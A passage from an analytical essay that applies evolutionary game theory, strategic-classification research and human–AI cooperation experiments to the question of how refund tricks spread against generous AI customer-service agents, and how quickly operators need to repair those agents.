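- Samaritan proposers, which always offer half.
- Samaritan receivers, which always reject the low offer. In spite of the name they are strict.
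- Discriminatory proposers, which predict what each receiver will accept and offer half only to those who insist on it.

At β = 0.1, a single Samaritan receiver brings both human groups to full fairness in the long run. A single Samaritan proposer makes the human proposers fair but leaves the receivers only partly insistent. At β = 100, Samaritan proposers affect neither group. Song and colleagues report that fairness then requires about 58 Samaritan receivers or about eight Discriminatory proposers.

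The payoffs explain why the generous proposers fail. A Samaritan proposer gives half to a receiver who insists on half and to one who would accept 10%. The receiver who would accept 10% also collects the low offers that the other rejects, so insisting on half never earns more. A human proposer who makes low offers keeps 0.9 if every receiver accepts them, while a Samaritan agent keeps 0.5. At β = 100, the chance that this human copies the agent is about four in a billion billion.

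The exact counts are open to some doubt. If all the human receivers accept low offers, a low offer still earns 0.57 on average when there are 58 strict agents, compared with 0.5 for a fair one. It earns less than 0.5 only when there are more than 80. Similarly, when all human proposers make low offers, a receiver gains by insisting on half only if there are more than 25 Discriminatory proposers, not eight. Since people at β = 100 almost never copy a lower earner, it isn't clear how a population would escape from unfairness with only 58 strict agents or eight Discriminatory proposers. The ranking of the agents is the same either way, because 25 is still far fewer than 80.

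Song and colleagues also varied the offers, the number of agents and β. Full fairness prevailed in about 88% of the settings with Samaritan agents and in about 50% of those with Discriminatory proposers. The comparison is uneven because the Samaritan runs had up to 100 agents in each role, including the strict receivers that account for most of the effect on fairness, while the Discriminatory runs had up to 100 agents in one role.

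The game shares a structure with refund abuse but doesn't describe it, since a receiver who accepts 10% is not an exploiter. Customers copy other customers and never the agent, so an agent that treats everyone equally well gives them no reason to change. The Discriminatory proposers succeed because they reward some receivers and not others. Like Zimmaro and colleagues, though, Song and colleagues assume that the agents read people without error, and they name imperfect recognition as a subject for later work.

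### Generous bots can make things worse

In the results so far, Samaritan agents have at worst had no effect. However, Si, He and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks*, found conditions in which generous bots reduce cooperation among humans.

The first simulations had 500 players who all met each other, with bots making up at most half of the group. The bots raised human cooperation when people gave little weight to payoffs. When imitation strength (the paper's equivalent of β) was above about 100, the humans defected as they would have without bots. The games also gave people less reason to defect than our example with b = 3 and c = 1. Defecting against a cooperator earned at most 20% more than mutual cooperation, compared with 50% more in our example.

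Si and colleagues then placed 100,000 players on a grid where each met only eight neighbors. Human cooperators can survive there without bots if the temptation to defect is small, below about 13% in these simulations, because they form clusters and mostly play each other. When imitation was strong, adding bots broke up these clusters. A defector next to a few bots earns a lot, so its neighbors copy it and defection spreads. Where the temptation was too large for clusters to survive, bots raised cooperation, but never above 10%, even when half of the players were bots.

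In one version, unlike the others, cooperation rises. Each human has a probability of cooperating, plays one move, and earns that move's payoff. The bots cooperate nine times in ten. When a bot happens to defect, it can earn more than the defectors around it, and some neighbors then copy its strategy of cooperating nine times in ten. This result depends on people copying a probability they cannot see. A real onlooker who saw the bot earn more by defecting would be more likely to learn to defect.

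The harmful mechanism in these simulations carries over to customer service more easily than the helpful one, because it only requires people to notice that someone nearby did well by exploiting the bot, without anyone having to imitate it.

### Whether forums mean high intensity of selection

Modelers generally pick values of β without measuring them. Song and colleagues, for example, tried 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. For refund tricks, we would want to know whether people on a forum behave as if β were high when they see a post with a screenshot of the money received.

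People may be quick to copy an exploit because the post shows the payoff, which may be large. Suppose β is 0.1 per dollar. Someone who sees another person earn one dollar more will copy them 52% of the time. If the gap is $38, the loss on a false claim in our first example, they will copy 98% of the time. The same person is therefore in the Samaritan-friendly range for small sums and far outside it for large ones. Capping each concession limits the loss per claim and also makes people less likely to copy the exploit.

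Forums also distort what people see, because those whose claims failed have less reason to post. If a trick earns $38 one time in ten, it is worth $3.80 per attempt, but a reader who sees only the successes will expect $38. This somewhat weakens the case for Discriminatory agents, which make exploitation unprofitable, because that deters people only if they hear about the refusals.

The Fermi rule fits less well on how many people act. Under the rule, a person who looks at a role model with equal earnings copies them half the time, and copies a higher earner more often. Presumably most people who read about refund fraud never try it. If they are just inattentive, the model only needs them to compare themselves with others less often, and the population reaches the same state later. If they are honest on principle, their behavior is as fixed as the agents', and the share of exploiters can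 never exceed the share of people willing to cheat. The operator may still lose money, because its break-even share of exploiters in our first example was only 5%.

Laboratory evidence on copying is mixed. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) found that players switched strategies more often as the payoff gap grew, but also often switched when no neighbor was doing anything different. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) argues that experiments often contradict the idea that people simply copy successful neighbors.

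A high β therefore seems to predict reasonably well which way a forum pushes its readers, at least when the sums are large, though it seems a poor guide to how many of them will change their behaviour. The models also keep the agent fixed, which is realistic only during the repair interval. After that the operator changes something too, as the AI developers do in *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), where both sides adapt.

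## Models of the race between copying a trick and repairing the agent

If the operator eventually repairs the agent, the damage depends on how far the trick spreads before then. A simple contagion model gives a rough estimate of how long the repair can safely take.

### How long the operator has

Let x be the share of an agent's interactions that involve a particular trick, and suppose that users learn the trick from others who already use it. The share then grows at the rate

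dx/dt = r × x × (1 − x)

where r measures how fast the trick spreads. Growth is slow at first because there are few users to learn from, and slow at the end because few people are left to learn. Mathematicians call this logistic growth. Starting from a share x0, the trick reaches the break-even share p* after a time

t* = (1/r) × ln[p*(1 − x0) / (x0(1 − p*))]

Suppose one interaction in 10,000 involves the trick at the start (x0 = 0.01%) and p* is 5%, as in the first refund example. The expression in square brackets is then about 526, or slightly more than nine doublings. If the number of people using the trick doubles daily at first, the operator has about 9 days, and if it doubles weekly, about 63. Both doubling times are illustrative assumptions.

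| Break-even share | Days if users double daily | Days if users double weekly |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 8 | 56 |
| 5% | 9 | 63 |
| 33% | 12 | 86 |
| 67% | 14 | 100 |

A business that can tolerate 13 times as many exploiters gains only about five days. Halving the speed of the spread gains nine.

A trick spreads faster when the concession is larger. Under the Fermi rule, r is the rate at which people compare themselves with others, multiplied by the difference between their chances of copying a higher earner and a lower earner. With β at 0.1 per dollar, as in the previous section, that difference is 96 percentage points for a trick worth $38 but only 24 for one worth $5. Capping the concession at $5 would slow the spread about fourfold, from nine days to about 35. The cap would also change p*, but the table shows that this matters less.

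### Repairing the agent again and again

Now suppose that the operator stops the trick every T days, and that a new one immediately starts from x0. The average share over a cycle is

ln(1 − x0 + x0 × e^(rT)) / (rT)

The next table uses daily doubling, with g at $2 and L at $38.

| Days between repairs | Share just before a repair | Average share | Operator's gain from generosity per 1,000 interactions |
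|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.3% | 0.3% | +$1,900 |
| 10 | 9% | 1.4% | +$1,440 |
| 12 | 29% | 4% | +$350 |
| 14 | 62% | 10% | −$2,000 |
| 21 | 99.5% | 37% | −$12,700 |

The average passes 5% only when repairs are more than about 12 days apart. Generosity starts losing money on day 9, but the profits from the quiet first week cover a few days of losses. After that, two extra days between repairs can turn a small gain into a large loss.

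This is an illustration, and different assumptions could easily overturn its result. If too few people were willing to cheat for exploiters ever to exceed 10% of interactions, their share would still reach 5% in about 10 days, but it would then level off, and the operator could wait about 20 days between repairs. If exploiters could never reach 5%, the operator would have no deadline for repairs.

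Partial repairs change the result much more. Suppose each repair stops 90% of the exploiters, while the rest change their story and continue. If the number of exploiters doubles daily, it returns to its earlier level in 3.3 days. With weekly repairs, the average share of exploiters settles at about 53%, compared with 0.3% when repairs are complete. Keeping it at 5% would require a repair every three and a half days.

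New tricks may also start with more users than the first one did, because the audience has already gathered. If the next trick begins with 0.1% of interactions, it reaches 5% in under six days, and the longest gap the operator can allow between repairs falls from 12 days to about eight. A very popular post could skip the slow start by reaching most of its readers on the first day. But new tricks take time to find, and the operator benefits from each day without one.

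### Who moves first

The users in this calculation copy whatever works today without considering how the operator will respond. Strategic classification studies people who adapt to a decision rule, such as a credit score or a spam filter, to get the result they want. Its standard model is a Stackelberg game, in which the leader, normally the operator, first deploys a rule, and the followers, normally the users, then find the best way to satisfy it.

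Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that the side that adapts more slowly in effect moves first, and the faster side responds. In their example of a spam filter, if the filter stays in place for months, spammers tune their emails to it, so the operator has moved first. If the operator instead retrains the filter every couple of hours and spammers change their emails once a week, almost all of the week's clicks depend on how the filter responded to the new emails. Spammers then do best by choosing emails to which the filter will respond mildly. An operator that can see how quickly users adapt can pick either role by choosing its own speed.

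Ride-sharing drivers have used this kind of foresight. Zrnic and colleagues cite research on drivers who went offline together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the shortage, and then came back.

By their first theorem, an operator that updates much more slowly than users ends up with the rule that serves it best, given that users will respond to it. If the operator updates much faster, the result is the outcome users would choose, given that the operator will respond to them. The proof requires a large difference in speed and users who learn well enough to do about as well, on average over time, as they would with the best single choice.

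Being slow lets the operator lead, but leading isn't always an advantage. The second theorem concerns logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Both sides do at least as well when the users lead, and for some parameters both do strictly better, so even the people gaming the system prefer a fast operator.

A simpler example, with linear regression, shows how that can happen. Each person can inflate their data by up to B standard deviations to get a higher predicted score. The more they inflate it, the less weight a well-fitted rule gives to that data. If everyone inflates by m, their gain is proportional to m/(1 + m²), which is largest at m = 1. Users who face a fast operator stop there, because inflating further would lower the weight enough to shrink their gain. Users who face a slow operator treat the weight as fixed and inflate by the full B. Both sides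 strictly prefer the fast operator if B is above 1 and are indifferent if B is 1 or less. With B = 2 and the true relationship scaled to a strength of 1, switching from a slow operator to a fast one raises the users' gain from 0.4 to 0.5 and cuts the operator's avoidable error from 0.4 to 0.25.

I would not lean on this example too heavily.

Everyone inflates by the same amount, so an operator at either speed could undo the inflation by subtracting a constant from every score, but the prediction rule has no constant term. The logistic version is closer to refund abuse, because only unqualified people manipulate their data. In simulations with B = 2, both sides did better with a fast operator when 10% or 50% of the population was qualified. At 90%, the operator's speed made no difference in the long run. A refund agent whose customers are mostly honest looks more like the 90% case.

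The users who hold back in these models also act as a single player. A forum member who uses a trick less often to delay its repair bears the whole loss from using it less, while everyone else who uses the trick shares the benefit, so people who copy tricks individually have little reason to hold back. A small group with a private trick has more reason to do so if heavy use draws the operator's attention, and it may decide to keep the trick off the forum.

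### Learning a hidden rule from other people

Zrnic and colleagues assume that users can see the current rule. Customers of a refund agent usually can't, so they have to work it out from what happened to other people.

*Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2022) models people who see only the scores of peers in their own group and estimate the scoring rule from them. A group can learn only about features on which its members differ. A group that buys only groceries, for instance, could not learn from its members' experience how an agent treats claims for electronics. The paper is mainly about effort that changes people's true quality, such as their ability to repay a loan. Even when the operator picks the rule that most improves average quality, one group can end up worse than it started because its members respond to an incomplete picture of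 the rule.

When users of a refund agent have unequal information, a trick can be widespread in one group and unknown in another. If a group accounts for 4% of the agent's traffic and half of its claims use the trick, the overall exploiter share rises by only two percentage points. An operator who watches only the overall share could miss the trick until it reaches a larger group.

Hiding a rule designed to withstand manipulation can make its predictions less accurate, because the rule relies on anticipating how people will respond, which is harder when they have to guess what the rule is. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) calls the extra prediction error the "price of opacity" and gives a condition under which it is positive, meaning that the operator does better by publishing the rule.

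*Transparency, Detection and Imitation in Strategic Classification* (Barsotti, Koçer and Santos, 2022) gives more support to secrecy, at least when detection is weak. It simulated 100 people applying to a bank. Rejected applicants could improve their real finances or, more easily, fake the figures the bank sees. The more precisely the bank explained its threshold, the more unqualified applicants got through, because those just below it knew exactly how much to fake. When detection was effective, precise explanations did not have this effect.

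In this model, the bank is more likely to catch bigger lies. It catches a lie of size f, on a scale from 0 to 1, with probability f^(1/φ), where a higher φ means better detection. A lie of size 0.2 is caught 0.8% of the time if φ is one third, 20% of the time if φ is 1, and 58% of the time if φ is 3. Small exaggerations are therefore the hardest to catch, and a well-informed cheat would choose them.

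Barsotti and colleagues also found that imitation reduced the number of unqualified people who got through. This seems to contradict the idea that tricks spread by copying, but their imitators copied the average behavior of a random group, including people who had not tried to cheat. As a result, applicants near the threshold faked too little to pass, while those far below it began to fake but still fell short. The bank also never retrained its classifier, so the simulation does not model a race between copying and repair.

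*Beyond Independent Manipulation* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) models the way people on a forum copy what worked for others. In the model, people rejected by a classifier can imitate accepted people whom they can see. The classifier is meant to treat similar people alike, so someone who becomes similar enough to an accepted person is likely to be accepted too. In the paper's simulations, imitators got past the classifier more often than people who worked out their own manipulation, and their advantage grew as the classifier's definition of "similar" became broader.

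Lv and colleagues tested classifiers on seven datasets, including credit defaults, spam and simulated fraud in mobile payments. Classifiers built on the assumption that people act independently typically lost 2–4% of accuracy when people imitated each other. Training on simulated imitation recovered some of the loss. On the payment data, accuracy under imitation was 86% with this training and 76% without it. The improvement persisted fairly well when people saw different examples from those in training. So an operator could prepare for copying before a particular trick appears, although the simulations don't show how fast copying happens.

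The two papers reach different conclusions about imitation largely because they make different assumptions about who gets copied. Refund tricks fit the second paper better. An agent that answers the same claim the same way every time is fair and predictable, so a story that worked for one customer will probably work for the next.

Making the agent stricter is not a reliable substitute for detecting false claims. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (Xie, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) models unqualified people who choose between cheating and honest effort. If the chance that the operator catches a cheat and the chance that honest effort succeeds add up to at least 1, raising the threshold for acceptance always leads more people to cheat, because honest effort loses its advantage as acceptance becomes rare. If they add up to less than 1, cheating is most common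 at some intermediate threshold. The model fits a loyalty discount, which customers can either earn or fake their eligibility for. It mostly doesn't fit refunds for damaged goods, because a customer whose fruit arrived fresh can't earn a refund through honest effort.

### When the slower side gains more

Biologists have studied a similar race between species that evolve together. Faster evolution is an advantage when one species is a parasite and the other its host. This is called the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. But many pairs of species help each other, and their conflict is over how to divide the benefits. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) showed that the slower species can then get the larger share, which they named the Red King effect. Because the slower species can't change quickly, its partner has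 to adapt to it.

*The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) sets out the game behind this result. In the version here, a customer with a genuine complaint wants a large credit from a shop, and the shop prefers to give a small one. The customer's payoff is listed first.

| | Shop gives way | Shop insists |
|---|---|---|
| Customer insists | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
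| Customer gives way | k, k | 1, 2 |

Either settlement is better for both sides than a standoff. A customer does better by giving way if the share of shops that insist is above (2 − k)/(3 − k), and a shop does better by giving way if the share of customers that insist is above the same threshold.

If k is 1.5, that threshold is one third. If the initial shares of customers and shops who insist are random, both sides start out better off giving way in 44% of cases and better off insisting in only 11%. In the more common case, the faster side gives way first, which lets the slower side insist. If k is 0.5, the threshold rises to 60%, and the two figures become 16% and 36%. The faster side then usually benefits, because it insists first. In general, Bergstrom and Lachmann found that being slow helps when k is above 1 and hurts when k is below 1.

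Veller and colleagues found that chance can overturn these results. In their finite populations, rare random changes of strategy occasionally move the whole system from one settlement to the other. Over the long run, which settlement prevails depends on how strongly each side responds to payoffs, not on how often it updates. This effect is the reverse of the short-run one, so a weaker response helps when k is small and hurts when k is large. In pure conflicts, by contrast, faster adaptation of any kind is an advantage in the long run.

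Group size and payoffs can also change whether faster or slower evolution wins. Gokhale and Traulsen (2013), in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, found that faster evolution may win when many individuals take part in each interaction, even where slower evolution wins in pairs. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms*, reversed the advantage in both directions by adding rewards or making the payoffs unequal.

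How much each side stands to lose can also determine how fast it adapts. *The Evolution of Scientific Credit* (2025) models senior and junior researchers who have to agree on whose name goes first on a paper. When the senior researchers contribute more, they lose more if a collaboration fails, so they adapt faster and concede credit they may deserve. A shop could be in the same position if it fears a bad review more than the customer fears losing a small store credit.

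Refund bargaining resembles this game when the complaint is real, both sides want to keep doing business, and they disagree only about the amount. A shop that raises its offer whenever customers protest teaches them to protest, but customers may come to accept terms that rarely change. A false claim is different because the exploiter gains what the operator loses, and the operator would usually be better off without that customer. This creates an arms race, in which repairing the agent quickly helps the operator.

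Most agents face both kinds of customer at once, and *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) shows how that can make speed a disadvantage. In the model, banks are either moderate or strict. Moderate banks accept all good applicants, but also bad ones who fake their data. Strict banks reject the fakers, but also good applicants who haven't paid to strengthen their applications. Banks and applicants both shift toward whatever earns more.

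In one example, 85% of loan applicants are good, and a good loan earns the bank 20 while a bad one loses 50. If every bad applicant fakes, a moderate bank makes 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 50, or 9.5 per applicant. A strict bank makes 17 per applicant once the good applicants have adapted, but nothing from those who haven't. When banks and users adapt at the same speed, 30% of starting points lead to moderate banks and universal faking. When banks adapt five times as fast, 52% do, because the banks give up on strictness before good applicants have had time to meet the higher standard.

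Couto and colleagues note that this doesn't entirely fit the findings of Zrnic and colleagues, and suggest that the difference may come from having many competing banks instead of one. Speed also doesn't change which outcomes are stable, only how often the system reaches each one. The moderate outcome lasts only while the share of bad applicants is below the break-even share of 20/(20 + 50), or 29%.

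Better detection changed the outcome far more than speed did. When moderate banks could recognize fakes, 96% of starting points led to moderate banks and honest applicants, even when half the applicants were bad to begin with. In another version, strict banks told rejected applicants how to qualify, and some starting points led to endless cycles in which banks relaxed, faking rose, banks tightened, and bad applicants went back to improving honestly until the banks relaxed again.

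Applied to a refund agent, these models imply that the operator should close individual tricks quickly but change the general terms slowly. The operator can't easily do both when the only available repair is to demand more proof from everyone. That stops the trick but also changes the terms for honest customers, and if their complaints soon lead the operator to relax the requirement, the trick may work again.

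## Experiments on whether people exploit cooperative machines

The models so far assume that people exploit an agent whenever they gain from it. But people often don't exploit each other, even when they would gain. Many give up money to repay a stranger's kindness, even in anonymous games played only once. Experimenters have tested whether people treat machines the same way, and have often found that people cooperate less with a machine than with a human. They call this difference the machine penalty.

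### Nine experiments with one-shot games

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments with 1,975 US participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person played one game once and knew whether the other player was a participant or an AI agent. Everyone received $0.50 plus a bonus of up to $2, usually at two cents a point. The AI was a simple program that cooperated as often as participants had with each other in the same game.

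In the Trust game, which had 403 participants, the first player could end the game at once, leaving both players with 30 points, or let the second player decide the outcome. The second player could then give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. 75% of second players chose the even split when a human had let them decide, but only 34% did when an AI had.

The exploiter share was therefore 25% for human first players and 66% for the AI. Trusting gains the first player 40 points if the second player repays it and loses 30 otherwise, so it breaks even at an exploiter share of 40/(40 + 30), or 57%. On average, trusting earned a human first player about 53 points and the AI about 24, compared with 30 for ending the game. But only 77 second players faced an AI that had trusted them, and with sampling error, the AI's true exploiter share could be anywhere from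 about 56% to 77%. Because that range includes the break-even share, the AI's loss is less certain than the gap between its exploiter share and that of human first players.

In three other games, both players chose at the same time. The table shows a participant's own payoff in points.

| | Both cooperate | Only the partner cooperates | Only the participant cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
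| Prisoner's Dilemma | 70 | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Chicken | 70 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Stag Hunt | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma here is a donation game with b = 70 and c = 30. Each player also gets 30 points whatever they choose. The next table shows how often people cooperated and how often they expected their partner to.

| | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
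|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

About 200 people played each of the last three games. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap among second players in the Trust game. The gaps in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken are less certain, because they are significant at the usual 5% level only in one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. In two-sided tests, both p-values would be just above 5%. The Stag Hunt difference is not significant in either test.

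### How the design separates exploitation from distrust

Someone who defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma may want the extra money or may fear that the partner will defect. The other games separate these motives. In the Trust game, the second player already knows that the partner has cooperated, so fear can't explain defection. The first player has nobody to exploit but has good reason to worry about the partner. First players trusted the AI as often as they trusted humans.

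In the game Chicken, a player who expects the partner to defect does better by cooperating, which earns 20 points instead of none. Distrust of machines should therefore have made people cooperate more with the AI, but they cooperated less.

Karpus and colleagues also considered whether people simply like to beat machines. In the Stag Hunt, a player who defects against a cooperative partner beats them by 50 points to zero, but would have earned 50 points more by cooperating. Few people did this to the AI. Among those who expected cooperation, 91% cooperated with the AI and 98% with a human. The researchers attribute this small difference to participants being less confident in their predictions about the AI. In general, people defected more against machines only where defecting earned them more.

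The researchers did not pay participants for accurate predictions, so some people may have answered carelessly. The last experiment, with 326 participants, avoided this problem by inferring expectations from choices. In this Reciprocity game, the first player could open by cooperating, which made sense only if they expected kindness in return. The second player could then take a safe payoff or risk it for the first player's benefit, with no chance of gaining more. The first player then chose between $1 each and $2 for themselves and nothing for the partner. Among first players, 86% opened by cooperating with a human and 91% with an AI. When the partner had taken the risk, 43% shared the money with a human and 22% with an AI.

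Participants who took everything felt much less guilty if their partner was an AI. Karpus and colleagues suggest that people may see a machine's cooperation as something it was built to do, not as a sacrifice they should reciprocate. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026), a review of the field, similarly distinguishes responding to a partner's actions from feeling obliged to repay them.

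Exploitation can also increase without much change in the overall cooperation rate. Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2024), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, had 402 people play the Prisoner's Dilemma with partners labeled human or AI. Participants cooperated in 52% of choices with humans and 49% with AI, which is not a significant difference. But 40.6% of defections against AI were exploitative, meaning the person expected their partner to cooperate, compared with 29.5% of those against humans. Exploitation therefore accounted for about 21% of all choices with AI and 14% with humans, while defection out of distrust accounted for 30% and 34%. An operator would care about this difference even though it barely shows in the total. Exploitation made up the largest share of defections when the partner was an AI labeled female.

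### Japan and the United States

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan. They translated the original instructions, offered similar payments, and compared the results with those of the 604 Americans who had played these two games in 2019.

| Share who cooperated | US, with a human | US, with an AI | Japan, with a human | Japan, with an AI |
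|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

In Japan, 44% of second players exploited an AI that had trusted them. This is below the break-even share of 57%, so trusting earned the AI about 39 points on average, more than the 30 from ending the game. In the United States, the same policy would have earned less than ending the game.

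The Japanese results don't prove that people there treat machines and humans alike. The ten-point gap in the Trust game is not statistically significant, but with both games combined, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one observed. The evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States is stronger, but it comes from the Trust game; in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the difference between the countries could be due to chance. The Japanese participants also played two years after the Americans, during the pandemic and on a different platform, so nationality may not be the only cause of the difference.

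Americans who exploited a partner also reported less guilt when it was an AI than when it was a human, averaging 0.7 and 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 6. Japanese participants who exploited an AI averaged 2.5 and reported similar guilt about exploiting humans. Guilt may hold people back, but the study shows only a correlation. Participants also rated their guilt after learning the outcome, and those who expected to feel guiltiest may have already chosen to cooperate.

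This makes it hard to claim that people in general tend to exploit machines. An operator can't assume that the American figure of 66% applies to its own customers, even in a game this simple.

### Conversation and repeated play

Unlike the AI in these one-shot games, a refund agent talks with its users and may meet them again. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) added both communication and repeated play. At two British university laboratories, 234 participants each played seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, either with OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 or with other participants. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing, so games lasted five rounds on average. In each round, a player earned 30 points if both cooperated, 17 if both defected, 37 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. Participants were paid eight pence per point for one randomly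 chosen game.

| Partner | Chat | Participants | Rounds in which participants cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 54 | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before the first round | 72 | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 54 | 85% |
| Human | Before every round | 54 | 76% |

One conversation before each game raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further conversations added almost nothing. There was no machine penalty when people could chat. If anything, they cooperated more with GPT-5.2 than with each other, though this difference was borderline and shrank to three points in the last three games. No human pairs played without chat, so the experiment can't show whether there was a penalty in that condition.

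GPT-5.2 was also much riskier to exploit than the AI in the Trust game. It cooperated in the first round of about 90% or more of games, but it usually retaliated against defection. Over an average game of five rounds, steady cooperation with it would earn 150 points. Constant defection against a tit-for-tat player would earn 37 in the first round and 17 in each of the other four, or 105 in total, so cooperating was also in the participant's own interest. Without chat, many participants missed this. An estimated 40% of them always defected, and when cooperation broke down, the human had almost always defected first.

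In over 95% of its conversations before the first round, GPT-5.2 warned people that it would punish defection. It also nearly always promised to cooperate, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the agreement. Anwar and Georgalos emphasize the agreement. The earlier finding that people cooperated fully with fair AI agents, but less with purely cooperative ones, suggests that the warning may matter too.

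GPT-5.2 didn't always carry out its threats. In the version with chat before every round, players who threatened punishment just after a partner's defection then defected only half the time. Anwar and Georgalos attribute this to the participants, but by their own counts GPT-5.2 made over 97% of the threats in that version. If it forgave half of all defections, a player who always defected would earn about 145 points in an average game, only five fewer than an honest player. Participants still cooperated in 85% of rounds, which is encouraging for generous strategies. But they played only seven short games and may not have discovered how lenient the model was.

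Repeated play does not reliably stop people from cooperating less when they know their partner is a bot. Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and others in which participants played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Some were told the truth about whether their partner was a human or a bot, and others were misled. Bots drew more cooperation from participants than humans did, but lost this advantage when participants knew they were playing with a bot.

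### A bot hidden in a group

In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) varied a bot's label and its behavior separately. Their 236 participants played a public goods game in groups of three humans and one bot. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared account. The experimenters multiplied the total by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players. Each token contributed therefore returned 1.5 tokens to the group but only 0.375 to the contributor.

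Some groups believed the bot was human, and others knew it was an AI. The bot either contributed everything, matched the group's previous average, or contributed nothing. Average contributions started at 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40, whether the bot was labeled human or AI. The estimated effect of the AI label was less than half a token, and the analysis ruled out effects larger than five tokens. That margin may be too narrow, because the analysis treated members of the same group as independent though they had all reacted to the same totals.

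The bot's strategy made no significant difference either. People gave about as much alongside a bot that contributed everything as alongside one that contributed nothing. But participants saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell which member was generous. They also couldn't exploit only the bot, since holding back tokens hurt the two other humans just as much. Mutzner and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to groups where nobody can identify individual contributions. They cite a 2025 study by Makovi and others that found a machine penalty when participants believed all their partners were machines.

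A refund agent's customers see exactly what it gives them, and no other customer is in the conversation to share the loss. In those respects, the Trust game is the better comparison.

### Who loses the money, and how much

In most of the experiments by Karpus and colleagues, no person lost anything when the AI lost points. Taking 100 points and leaving a program with none may be sensible and harmless, and it doesn't necessarily predict how people treat a shop.

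Four of the nine experiments repeated the Trust game and Chicken with new descriptions of the AI. Half of the 636 participants learned that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented. These participants still exploited the AI more than they exploited humans in the Trust game. In Chicken, cooperation rose, which the researchers attribute partly to greater caution and goodwill during the pandemic. An unnamed institution is more like a large retailer than a fruit seller who earns one yuan per order. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues cite research in which people shared more with a computer when they knew its earnings went to another person.

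However, people don't always cooperate with a machine that plays for a human. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) reports on an experiment by Fabian Dvorak and others with more than 3,000 participants. ChatGPT made decisions in five games on behalf of real people, who kept the money. Partners who knew this cooperated less, mainly because they expected ChatGPT to be selfish. But it was usually generous, so their caution cost both sides money.

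This contradicts the finding by Karpus and colleagues that people expect as much cooperation from AI as from humans. This may be because their original instructions described the AI as sensitive to outcomes in a humanlike way. But the later participants who never saw that description didn't expect less cooperation either. The disagreement is unresolved, but it matters less for refunds, because a customer who distrusts the agent can still ask it for money.

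The sums were small in all of these experiments. Exploiting the AI in the Trust game earned an extra $0.60. A single defection against GPT-5.2 earned 56 pence, and only if that game was chosen for payment. Keeping all 100 tokens in a round of the public goods game was worth about four pence. Defecting in a game is allowed and carries no penalty beyond the game, while a false claim for a $38 refund offers far more money but requires a lie and risks a closed account. It isn't obvious whether the extra money or these deterrents matter more.

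### From willingness to spread

None of these experiments let participants tell each other what had worked. The researchers displayed the payoffs and, in most cases, tested whether people understood them, so nobody had to discover a trick or hear about one. The results therefore measure willingness to exploit a machine, not how fast exploitation spreads. They also don't show whether people copy those who earn more, or what happens when customers can share tactics, as the staff and journalists who bargained with AI shopkeepers could.

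In the contagion model from the previous section, a trick still spreads faster when more people are willing to cheat. If each person who uses the trick tells the same number of others, and only willing people take it up, its initial growth rate is proportional to the share of people who are willing. In the Trust game, 66% of Americans exploited the AI, while 25% exploited a human. If the nine-day example assumed that 66% of people were willing, the same spread would take about three and a half weeks with 25% willing.

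## Experiments on whether people copy those who earn more

Someone willing to cheat still has to hear of a trick and decide to use it. The contagion model rests on the assumption that people take up a trick because its users earn more. But people also copy what most others do, whatever it pays. When few people know a trick, copying higher earners helps it spread, while copying the majority holds it back.

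Let x be the share of customers who use a trick. Suppose each customer looks at three others at random and does what most of them do. A customer then uses the trick only if at least two of the three do, which has probability 3x² − 2x³. Suppose instead that each customer looks at one other person and copies that person only if that person earns more. Those already using the trick then keep it, and a fraction x of the rest adopt it. The table shows the share of customers using the trick after everyone has updated once.

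| Share using the trick now | After copying the majority of three | After copying a higher earner |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 2% |
| 10% | 3% | 19% |
| 40% | 35% | 64% |
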